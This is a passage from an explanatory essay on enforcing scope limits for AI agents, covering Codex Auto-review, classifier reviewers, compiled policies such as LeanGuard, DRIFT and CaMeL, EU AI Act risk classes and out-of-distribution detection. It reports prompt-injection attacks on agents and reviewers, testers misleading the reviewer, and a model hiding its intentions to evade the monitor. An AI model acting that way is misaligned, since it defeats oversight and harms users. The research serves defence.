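OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, *Auto-review*, that relies more on a sandbox. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and must request approval to go beyond it, for example to contact a blocked website. A second agent decides whether to grant the request. Anthropic's classifier examines every shell command that no fixed rule allows, whereas Auto-review does not examine commands that the sandbox already permits.

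*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer method after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person would therefore have handled 3 interruptions instead of 720.

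The arrangement sensibly uses a fixed boundary based on form for the great majority of actions and a model that judges meaning for the exceptions. OpenAI advises users to improve the sandbox first if too many routine actions need review. The arrangement's weakness is that harm inside the sandbox gets no review, so an agent can delete the wrong files in its own workspace without approval.

The reviewing agent also receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. It sees tool results and can run read-only checks, so it could open a configuration file to find out what `make clean` deletes. But an attacker who controls that file could then insert text into the reviewer's input. The blog post *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* reports that the reviewer records an action's risk separately from the user's authorisation for it. This could help with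 the kind of error Anthropic describes, in which the classifier recognises the danger but misjudges what the user consented to.

OpenAI's own tests gave these results:

- Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved.
- It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.
- It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that ran an attacker's code, stole secrets or uploaded data. This fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data.

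The 99.1% is hard to interpret because it measures agreement with users. If users approve almost everything, some requests that Auto-review denied may have been dangerous ones the user missed. Trębacz and colleagues also say that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer. They warn against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions, which could make its request look harmless or stay within the sandbox.

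Outside evidence on Auto-review is scarce. Wu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tasks occur inside the workspace, where Auto-review doesn't act. Trajectory Labs tested it in July 2026 by running 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, but Anthropic commissioned the work. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5.83% of runs with Auto-review, roughly two-thirds lower than the 19.03% with full access and no reviewer.

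No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without it, so almost all of the resistance came from the models themselves. The attacks were also optimised against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation.

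Another outside test suggests that these systems improve when attackers help find their faults. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode and gave Anthropic some of its successful attacks. After Anthropic changed the classifier, Apollo tested the new version on attacks it had not shared. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

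### Risk classes in EU law

Governments also define scopes by risk. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including human oversight, record-keeping and risk management. Legislators mostly decided in advance which systems count as high-risk by listing uses they considered risky, so the Act doesn't require anyone to calculate the risk of each action.

A system can be high-risk under the Act either because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose appears in a list that covers areas such as education, employment and access to essential services. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

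The same program can therefore fall inside or outside the class depending on its use, which can't be determined by inspecting the model's code. The shop's refund agent isn't on the list. If the shop used the same model to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that use would be high-risk, because the list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud.

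Providers and regulators still have to interpret the list. A provider can claim an exemption if a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting documents. The provider must document this judgment, and regulators can later disagree with it. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

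The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that date. Legislators also postponed the duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

For general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, the Act has a test that a program could compute. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations in training. A common estimate of this quantity is

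*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would need about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above it.

The model's dangers are unlikely to change in any important way between those two figures. Legislators used computation because developers can measure it before they finish a model, and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Like any such rule, the threshold can be over-inclusive and under-inclusive. For example, better training methods could produce a dangerous model that falls below it.

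The Act allows exceptions on both sides of the threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, but may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering factors such as its capabilities and number of users. Whether the provider or the Commission must argue first therefore depends on the threshold, but a semantic judgment can determine the model's final classification.

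The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest a separate threshold of 10²³ operations to help determine which models count as general-purpose. It applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

### Verified identity as a stand-in for purpose

Some risks depend mostly on who is asking. A request to find a weakness in a company's login page may come from the company's own security team or from a criminal, and the text can be the same. A developer can refuse all such requests, which hampers defenders, or accept them only from people it has checked.

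OpenAI has taken the second approach with GPT-6 Astra's cyber features. The version it released publicly in September 2026 refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access, with looser safeguards, through its Daybreak programme. In February it had already introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals verify their identity to use its models with fewer restrictions.

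As with the shop's list of tools, a program only checks the list. Someone at OpenAI first makes the semantic judgment that a person or organisation is likely to use the features for defence.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to such a model and 100 of them are attackers. If the vetting accepts 90% of the legitimate applicants and 5% of the attackers, it admits 8,910 legitimate users and 5 attackers. Attackers make up 1% of the applicants but only about 0.06% of the users admitted. The 990 legitimate applicants who are refused are likely to include students and independent researchers, who have no employer to vouch for them. Whether five attackers are tolerable depends on how much damage one of them could do.

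Identity is also weak evidence of what a person will do later. An employee of a security company can turn to crime, and a thief can take over an approved account. An approved user's agent can also become a confused deputy if it reads an injected instruction. A developer that relies on identity therefore still has a reason to monitor approved users. Verification makes that monitoring more useful because the developer knows whom to exclude or report if it finds misuse.

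The shop could use identity in a similar way by letting the agent pay small claims from customers who have bought from the shop for years. This would spare most honest customers a request for a photograph. But it would also give a dishonest customer a reason to make a few small purchases, wait, and then falsely report a broken lamp.

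## Turning a scope defined by meaning into checks a program can run

A deployer can reduce the number of semantic judgments needed while an agent is running by making some of them beforehand. People can compile a written policy into code before launch, a model can write checks for each new task, or software can track where each piece of data came from and restrict what that data may influence. A program then applies the earlier decision, including any mistake in it, to every tool call. A restriction can also be lost between components even when each one enforces its own rules correctly, as Zhou and Zhang point out in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026).

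### The refund rule, clause by clause

The shop's rule is "refund only goods that arrived damaged, reported within 30 days". To compile it, someone has to turn each phrase into a test and settle what the phrase covers:

| Words in the rule | Test a program can run | What the translator has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund" | The call is `issue_refund` | Whether vouchers and replacements count |
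| "goods" | The amount is no more than the item's price | Whether the customer also gets the delivery charge back |
| "arrived" | The order record has a delivery date | Whether a parcel left with a neighbour has arrived |
| "damaged" | The order record contains a finding of damage | Who makes the finding, and from what evidence |
| "reported within 30 days" | The report came at most 30 days after delivery | Whether a first message without a photograph counts as a report |

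The last clause is easy to get wrong, even though it looks the simplest. The refund agent's list of eligible orders, described earlier, contains orders that arrived in the last thirty days. This limits when the refund can be made, but the rule limits when the customer can report the problem. The customer in the earlier example lost the refund because of this mismatch, despite reporting the broken lamp on day 28. Both versions are valid date comparisons, so a program can't detect the error unless someone has specified which one the shop meant.

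A corrected version for an order *o* and an amount *a* is

allow(*o*, *a*) ⇔ own(*o*) ∧ (*r* − *d* ≤ 30) ∧ damage(*o*) = yes ∧ 0 < *a* ≤ min(*p*, 200)

Here own(*o*) means that the order belongs to the customer, *d* is the delivery date, *r* is the date of the first report, *p* is the price, and ∧ means "and". The program can evaluate the whole line only because damage(*o*) is now an entry in the shop's records. Whoever writes that entry now makes the judgment about the lamp.

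That can be an employee or a model. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates facts a program can compute from facts a model has to read out of text. The model picks each answer from a short fixed list, and ordinary code combines the answers and decides. In the shop, a model could look at the photograph and choose "damaged", "not damaged" or "unclear". A convincing lie could still lead the model to choose wrongly, but the model couldn't raise the ceiling or extend the deadline.

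ActGov also checks its policies before deployment. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, looks for a combination of facts *r* and a decision *v* such that

Domain(*r*) ∧ *P*(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬*A*(*r*, *v*)

The solver looks for a possible situation in which the policy *P* produces a decision that breaks a stated requirement *A*. If it proves that none exists, the policy meets the requirement in every situation the facts can describe. With the requirement "never refund when the finding is unclear", the solver would catch a rule that paid such claims. It wouldn't catch the wrong date in the thirty-day clause unless someone had also written the correct date as a requirement.

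Policies that pass these checks can still fit an agent's tasks badly. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which agents often have to act on information from third parties, an agent without a defence completed 76.7% of tasks when nobody attacked it. It completed 60.0% with policies that Zhang and colleagues had developed on part of AgentDyn, and 10.0% with policies developed on another benchmark, AgentDojo. No attack succeeded under the AgentDojo policies, but this is weak evidence in their favour because the agent could do so little.

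### LeanGuard's compiled policies

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compiled the written policies of three simulated businesses, a retailer, an airline and a telecom company, into Lean, a programming language that also supports computer-checked proofs. A rule can permit a class of calls, add a requirement or forbid a call. LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and every test runs without error.

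Rules can also refer to the past. They can test whether a condition was true at the previous relevant event, was ever true, or has stayed true since some event. The shop could use such a rule to require the agent to look up an order before refunding it.

LeanGuard comes with a proof that its decisions match a separate mathematical definition of the policy language for every possible history of calls. An AI tool drafted the rules from the prose policy and people corrected them, ending with 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines. The proof doesn't cover this translation from prose to code, so it can't rule out any misreading that the reviewers missed.

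It is harder to establish how much of a real policy can be compiled. Sankar and colleagues formalise what they call the "tool-enforceable subset" but don't report what share of the written clauses it contains. A language model judged the guarded runs against the full written policies, which gives a rough indication of what the compiled rules left out. In the runs where agents received an explanation after each refusal, the judge flagged 97 executed calls, 34 of which concerned behaviour for which LeanGuard had no rule, such as when to transfer a customer to a person. These counts don't measure coverage, because some of the flagged behaviour wasn't in the written policies either, and the judge was also one of the models under test.

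The test used five Qwen models on 278 tasks each, or 1,390 runs per condition. Without LeanGuard, the agents changed the company's data with at least 33 calls that the compiled policy forbids, in 28 runs (about 2%). The true number may be higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented. With LeanGuard there were none, because by design it runs only calls that it has allowed.

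Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when a refusal gave no reason. When the agent was also told which rule it had broken and given a hint, success was 70.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Whether the lower success rate is acceptable depends on how bad the 2% are. A shop might accept it for payments but not for changes that an employee can easily reverse.

LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, 164 of them under two rules that are stricter than the businesses' own policies.

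The fit was worse in a second benchmark, where the researchers let agents read records but not change them. Direct prompt injections succeeded in 5.9% of runs, down from 57.9%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the medical tasks, the policy blocked even registering the patient, and completion fell from 45.9% to 0.3%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75%.

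Under LeanGuard's consent rules, many actions require the customer to have confirmed that exact action. A program can't judge this from the conversation, so it checks that a matching, unused record of consent exists. The proof covers this check, but in the experiments a separate model read the conversation and produced the record. Some of its records were wrong, including an approval that left out the customer's payment limit.

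### Repairing a refused call

LeanGuard can also look for an acceptable version of a call it has refused. Of 1,613 refusals under the policies, 252 were due to argument values, and the rest needed something else, such as an earlier step or the customer's approval. For each of the 252, LeanGuard tried up to 32 alternative calls in order of preference and returned the first that it could prove the policy allows. It found one in 88 cases (35%), usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the alternative call sent a refund to the order's original payment method.

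Sankar and colleagues ran this search after the experiment, so no agent received a repair. In 22 cases the agent had later made the repaired call on its own, and 16 of those runs succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests the repairs may be useful, but agents that found the right call unaided may have been doing better in general.

The proof shows that the policy allows the new call, but not that the customer wants it. For example, a customer might ask for store credit because the bank has closed the card used for the order. Sending the refund to that card instead could satisfy the policy and still leave the customer without the money. People therefore have to write a separate condition that specifies which changes preserve the customer's intent.

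### When compiled checks raise task success

*Reason Less, Verify More* found that four small checking programs made an agent more useful on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, although extra checks usually have the opposite effect. The programs raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a second set of 750 runs. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

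The checks help because the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that the policy forbids, and the benchmark then marks the task as failed because the database is wrong. A check that refuses the cancellation gives the agent a chance to do something else. On the 26 tasks where a check refused at least one call, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 could be due to chance.

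Such a gain requires tools that carry out forbidden requests, rules that a program can check using only the call and the database, and tasks that lead agents to break those rules. In the retail part of the benchmark, the tools already refuse many forbidden requests, so a check that duplicates those refusals prevents few further violations but can still block valid requests by mistake. Adding a set of checks there lowered success from 62.5% to 57.8%. A programming error that blocked corrected requests explains much of the drop, which could also be due to chance. LeanGuard with explanations also lowered success on retail tasks, by 7.9 points, but raised it on airline tasks by 2.4 points.

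The checks worked particularly well against lies that records could expose. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks solved this task in all 16 attempts, while agents without them solved it at most once in 16. The checks worked because the program used the booking record instead of the customer's claims. The shop could check a delivery date against its records in the same way, but not a report of damage.

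How well each check worked depended on how accurately it translated the intended scope into code. The cancellation check refused 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage check refused 42, but 40 of those were calls that the correct solution makes, and removing the check raised the success rate. Both programs were deterministic and easy to audit, so a deployer who inspected only those properties would have had no reason to prefer either.

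When a check crashes, LeanGuard refuses the call, while the system in *Reason Less, Verify More* lets it through so that faulty code doesn't block legitimate work. For `issue_refund`, refusing is probably better, because an employee can pay a delayed refund more easily than recover a wrong one.

### Checks that a model writes for one task

A policy for every refund the shop might make has to be looser than a policy for one task. Several systems therefore have a model read the task and write a narrow policy for it, which a program then enforces. According to Zhou and Zhang, Conseca derives such policies from context the deployer designated as trusted. Progent checks each tool call and its arguments against symbolic rules, and requires approval before the rules can expand.

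Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, measured what each part of such a system contributes. DRIFT works as follows:

1. Before the agent reads any outside material, a planning model lists the functions that the task needs, in order, and writes a checklist for the arguments of each. If the user wants a flight from Paris to London, an injected request for a flight from London to New York fails the checklist even though it uses the same function.
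2. The system compares each call with the plan. Calls that match go ahead.
3. If a call departs from the plan but only reads data, it also goes ahead. If it changes data or contacts someone, a model judges whether it fits the user's request. If the model says no, the system asks the user.
4. Another model looks for instructions in each tool result that conflict with the user's request, and the system removes them before the agent reads the result.

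These are the results for GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan and checklists | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| The same, with a model judging departures | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| The same, with injected instructions removed | 57.3% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also prevented about a third of the useful work. The success rate on tasks that took three or more steps dropped sharply, probably because the planner hasn't read anything yet and can't predict what the agent will find. Letting a model judge departures from the plan recovered most of the lost work but let some attacks through. DRIFT's best result therefore depends on semantic judgment at run time, though only for those departures.

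The plan protects the user because an attacker can't influence it. But the refund agent's requests come from customers, so the shop would have to derive the policy from its own staff's instructions.

Even then, the model can misread them. Suppose a manager writes, "Refund the lamps that arrived broken on Tuesday." Forty customers received a $60 lamp that day, and six of them reported damage. If the model translates the instruction as "orders containing a lamp, delivered on Tuesday", the program permits up to 40 × $60 = $2,400 in refunds, although the manager meant 6 × $60 = $360. An attacker can't use an injected instruction to add an order to the list, but can use one to request a refund on any of the 34 orders the manager didn't mean to include.

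A policy can also follow the plan too closely. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report, one that processes approved records locally and one that sends a larger set to an outside service. A policy written for the second plan may contain nothing that the plan doesn't need, and still permit a disclosure that the task didn't require. They recommend searching for an adequate plan π that satisfies

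*A*(π) ⊆ *G*

before anyone asks for more permission. *A*(π) is the authority that the plan needs, and *G* is the authority already granted. If the refund agent can send unclear photographs to an employee, for example, it doesn't need permission to upload them to an image-analysis company.

A policy that confines an agent to its task may also leave out the company's own rules. When Sankar and colleagues ran Progent on their three businesses, forbidden changes occurred in 2.6% of runs, compared with 2.0% without a guard. The difference could be due to chance, and the comparison comes from the developers of a competing system. The omission is still plausible, since a customer's task can call for a cancellation that the airline prohibits.

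### Restrictions lost on the way to the tool

A correct policy usually still has to be translated into the terms used by the system that enforces it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The written policy specifies both the content and the recipient, but the credential that the system issues shows only that the agent may send mail. The mail service would therefore deliver any text to anyone, even though it checks the credential correctly.

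Their condition for a faithful translation is

α(*E*) ⊆ Allowed(*P*)

*E* is the set of effects that the credentials and checks let happen, α restates those effects in the policy's vocabulary, and Allowed(*P*) is what the policy *P* permits. In the example, *E* includes an email to Bob, which the policy does not permit, so the translation fails. A program can test this condition if people have described both the policy and the tools' effects in a sufficiently simple formal language, but the result depends on those descriptions. For example, a system called ceLLMate restricts browser agents by linking actions such as making a purchase to the web requests that carry them out. If the list omitted the request sent by a site's one-click order button, the agent could use that button to buy things.

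*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcing scope in the operating system, so that the checks also cover the processes a tool starts. The design ties each permission to the individual requests these processes make for files and connections. This closes a gap but moves enforcement further from the meaning of the task. Zou and colleagues observe that an injected instruction in a tool's response is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system requests, so their design also filters what the agent reads and tracks the origin of what it remembers.

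### Tracking where data came from

Injected text can do less damage if the system remembers that it came from a stranger. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and restricts what data with that label may influence or where it may go. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, use labels with three parts: a sensitivity level *s*, a set of categories *C* such as credentials, and a mark *t* for whether the source is trusted. When an operation combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

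(max(*s*₁, *s*₂), *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂, *t*₁ ∧ *t*₂)

A program can label data produced from two inputs by using the inputs' labels, without reading their contents. The result is as sensitive as the more sensitive input, belongs to every category that either input belongs to, and counts as trusted only if both inputs do. If the refund agent writes an email from a confidential order record and an untrusted gift note, the email is labeled confidential and untrusted.

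CaMeL, the best-known system of this type, separates planning from data processing. It uses the user's request to plan the steps and the flow of data before the agent reads anything else. An interpreter then tracks which values depend on which and checks a policy at each tool call. FIDES tracks the confidentiality and trustworthiness of data throughout an agent's work. Zhou and Zhang explain that it relies on trusted code around each tool to label the results.

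Someone has to choose those labels. The shop's programmers might mark everything from `look_up_order` as trusted because it comes from the shop's own database. But the order record includes the gift note, which a customer typed. Even if the tracking worked correctly, it would then treat text injected through the note as trusted at every step.

In Agenra's own example, an agent has to remove the private fields from a report and send the rest to Alice. A policy that requires the email's content to have a public label allows any public text, even text unrelated to the report. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore add a rule that the content must come from the tool that removes private fields. An agent can still run that tool on an attacker's text and send the result. A further rule about the tool's input blocks this and still allows all six legitimate orders of the steps. The monitor would have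 enforced any of these versions exactly, but it could not have detected that the earlier ones were incomplete.

The refund rule raises another difficulty because the decision to pay depends on the customer's claim, and the customer is an untrusted source. A strict policy that kept untrusted data from influencing payments would block every refund, so the shop would have to make an exception. Specialists use the term endorsement for an exception that lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. (Declassification is the corresponding exception for releasing confidential data.) The shop could limit the exception to a single fact, so that a customer's message can affect the finding of damage but never the amount or the order number.

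Restricting a message to "yes" or "no" doesn't determine who is entitled to send it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a source may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft has approval for release. The answer carries almost no information, but it can lead to confidential data leaving the organisation.

### What data tracking costs

In independent tests, CaMeL was very secure but completed far fewer tasks than undefended agents. Li and colleagues found that no attack on AgentDojo succeeded against it with GPT-4o mini. Without an attack, it completed about 38% of tasks, compared with 64% for the undefended agent, and used about seven times as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested four models, which completed 18% to 31% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 65% to 88% without it. Both papers promote competing defences, and the second adapted CaMeL to fit its tests, so CaMeL's developers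 might well get better results. Still, both groups found a large drop in completed tasks, which is reason to expect one.

The benefit may also be smaller for current models. In the second set of tests, only 3% to 7% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against the undefended agents. A deployer might reasonably go without the defense and accept those attacks to avoid losing work on a low-risk task, but probably should not if the agent can empty a bank account.

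Both papers report that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn. AgentDyn tasks often require the agent to learn what to do next from a message or web page, but CaMeL fixes the agent's steps before it reads any of these. An assistant told to "do whatever is on my manager's list" has the same problem, because the list is data that also contains the instructions. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising such cases in advance, for example by accepting instructions from the manager's list within a bounded set of actions, though someone then has to choose that set.

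Checks at tool calls also miss harm that appears only in the agent's final answer, such as the injected hotel recommendation described earlier. Li and colleagues leave that case to the model that looks for conflicting instructions.

### Changing a compiled policy

When a business revises its rules, widening a permission can block actions that were allowed before. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example about deleting files that applies equally to refunds. Suppose an agent's first permission allows one refund on order B, its second allows one on order A, and the program counts each refund against the first permission that fits. The agent can refund A and then B. If the shop widens the first permission to cover either order, a refund on A uses up that permission and leaves none for B. The agent can also now refund A twice, once under each permission.

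A policy revision can break existing work even if each permission is reasonable by itself, so Agenra checks whether every sequence of calls that worked under the old policy still works under the new one. Its developers tested the checks on 51 revisions they wrote. The checks approved all 21 that preserved the existing work and none of the 30 that broke some of it.

An approved revision can still be unsafe. In the example of the report for Alice, raising the limit from one email to two passed because it preserved every legitimate sequence, but it also allowed a second email, which the original task had ruled out.

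## Does a checkable boundary avoid the need to generalize?

A deployer who distrusts a model in new situations may prefer limits that a program can check, because the program only has to apply the same test each time. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can trust an AI system to behave well in situations that its developers did not foresee.
2. Only a person or a model can recognise the edge of a scope defined by meaning, and to do so they must generalise, applying what they learned from past cases to new ones.
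3. A fixed program can recognise the edge of a syntactic scope without generalising.
4. A deployer who uses a syntactic scope therefore doesn't depend on generalisation.

A checkable boundary can limit the largest loss an agent can cause without relying on generalization, if the check measures that kind of loss. Whether the agent's permitted actions are acceptable still depends on how well the agent generalizes.

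### How much to distrust behaviour in new situations

The first premise is too strong. The best models in OffTopicEval refused more than 95% of disguised off-topic questions, even though no deployer could have listed those questions beforehand.

The argument requires only the weaker claim that a deployer can't calculate how often a system will fail in situations unlike the ones it tested. Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on 3,000 claims and finds no mistakes. If future claims resemble the tested ones, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If fraudsters later learn which false claims the agent approves, that figure no longer applies, and the shop can't calculate a new one from the old test.

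Attackers make the problem worse because they choose the situation. Bhattarai and Vu argue that a model which receives instructions and outside material as one stream of text can only tell them apart by their content, which an attacker can imitate. They conclude that some attack always has a non-zero chance of success. Their proof is a sketch and gives no estimate of that chance, and they accept that training can lower it. But a low chance may be enough for a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is

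1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If software could recognise any unfamiliar input and stop, the shop might not need to define "damaged" for every case. The agent could handle claims like those in the test and pass the rest to an employee. Researchers call the recognition of unfamiliar inputs "out-of-distribution detection".

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, study when it is possible. A detector learns from familiar examples only, and then receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In the simplest version, its error rate is

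*R* = (1 − α)*R*ᵢₙ + α*R*ₒᵤₜ

where *R*ᵢₙ is the share of familiar inputs it rejects, *R*ₒᵤₜ is the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts, and α is the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar. Detection is learnable if some method gets as close as one likes to the lowest achievable error, given enough examples, whichever of the possible distributions the inputs come from.

Fang and colleagues prove that no method can reliably detect unfamiliar inputs if they may overlap with familiar ones in any way. Under some conditions, this is impossible even if the two never overlap. They find that detection is possible in some cases, such as when an image's content and style both differ clearly from those of familiar images. They recommend designing different detectors for different settings rather than expecting one to work everywhere.

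In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show what extra knowledge can help. Their method accepts an input only if that knowledge and the examples rule out the possibility that it is unfamiliar. Suppose a detector measures only the brightness of a photograph, on a scale from 0 to 100, and its designers know that every unfamiliar photograph differs from every familiar one by more than 5. With familiar examples at 40 and 52, the detector can safely accept anything from 35 to 45 and from 47 to 57. It has to reject 46 until it gets more examples, even though 46 may be familiar.

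The designers can't learn the minimum difference of 5 from the examples, because none of the examples is unfamiliar. They have to get it from somewhere else, and they also have to choose a measurement that matters. Brightness might not matter, since a dishonest customer's photograph of a broken lamp could be as bright as an honest customer's.

Detectors in common use have a related weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard detector looked for images whose features inside the classifier were far from those of the training images. Given one dog and one familiar image, the detector ranked the dog as less familiar only 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, because the classifier had never needed to learn what distinguishes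 a dog from a cat.

Other detectors measure uncertainty about the label, but a classifier can be confident about an image from none of its classes. Li and colleagues argue that larger models and more data don't remove this mismatch. Some detectors still do reasonably well on standard tests, and one might detect that a customer has sent a photograph of a dog instead of a lamp. But no detector can find the boundary of a scope if the deployer has no idea how the cases outside it will differ.

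### Drawing a semantic boundary conservatively

A deployer can also accept that a model must generalise, but make it generalise less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed this in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*. The system should learn a concept that is simple but also includes as few things as possible. In his example, a person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. Four rules fit these answers but disagree about other numbers:

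| Rule | 7 | 9 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | No | No |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | No | No | No |

The list of four numbers is the most cautious option, but it isn't simple and it excludes every new case. Yudkowsky wants something like the rule about primes.

Suppose the shop's employees have approved refunds for a lamp, a mug and a mirror, each under $80 and each with a photograph of broken glass or china. A conservative agent might refund a broken $30 vase but pass a claim for a $150 table with a cracked leg to an employee. It would refuse a greater number of honest claims at first, but an employee could still pay them.

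This approach is appealing because people don't have to think of every danger. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has to make a burrito after seeing five safe ones. If it stays close to those five, it is less likely to use a poison that nobody thought to forbid. But it still has to generalise enough to make a sixth burrito. It also needs a concept of burritos themselves, not pictures of them, since a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical. The shop has the same difficulty with photographs of lamps.

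Yudkowsky also warns that a powerful system searching for extreme solutions might find a dangerous one even within a narrow concept. He suggests having the system flag unusual steps for a person to check. One reader objected, in Arbital's *To me, the most natural way*, that the approach still depends on good beliefs about what "burrito" means. The proposal concerned hypothetical future systems and included no experiments, so it is better evidence of what a cautious boundary would need than of how well one would work.

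### A map limit and "light rain"

Engineers of automated vehicles have long had to turn meaning into checkable limits. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines monitoring this domain as testing whether the current conditions, as the vehicle's sensors measure them, satisfy a written specification.

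A driverless taxi might be limited to one part of a city and to dry weather or light rain. For the first limit, a program compares the car's position with a line on a map. If the position can be wrong by a few metres, the manufacturer can draw the line further in.

To make "light rain" checkable, the manufacturer first has to choose a number, say 2.5 millimetres an hour. If 2 millimetres fall in five minutes and the rain then stops, the hourly total is under the limit, but the rate during those five minutes was 24 millimetres an hour, almost ten times the limit. The manufacturer therefore also has to choose the period and place of measurement. BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, a British guide, covers how to describe rainfall in space and time.

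Once the manufacturer has made these choices, the limit on rain can be as syntactic as the one on the map, as long as the car measures rain with something like a rain gauge. If a trained model estimates the rain from camera images, comparing the estimate with 2.5 is still mechanical, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the model generalises. The third premise is therefore true of the comparison but not always of the measurement. The 2024 formalization describes measurement techniques as largely unstandardised.

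The number may also be a poor guide to whether the car can drive safely. Spray from a lorry can blind a camera after the rain has stopped. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) warns that limits on a whole system don't always match the limits of the data its learned parts can handle. It adds that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the conditions.

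*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead derives the boundary from performance. It learns the conditions in which an object detector was reliable on a training dataset and turns them into a specification that people can read. The boundary therefore reflects performance only on that dataset.

Even with the map limit, conditions inside the line can change. A street festival can take place there, and drivers may start to behave differently. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal on how to apply new UN rules for automated driving, points out that the operational design domain contains no definition of traffic behaviour. Another WMG proposal notes that the values of different conditions can depend on each other. For example, a car might cope with light rain at 50 kilometres an hour and with dry roads at 80, but not with light rain at 80, which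 separate checks on rain and speed would miss.

Recognising the boundary is also not enough to make a car safe, because the car may be moving when it gets there. If the refund agent's software refuses a call, an employee can usually pay the customer later, but a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) describes the usual response, in which the car reduces its functions or moves to a "minimal risk condition". According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), some monitors start this response before the car reaches the boundary, and research shows that when and how a car stops after a fault affects safety.

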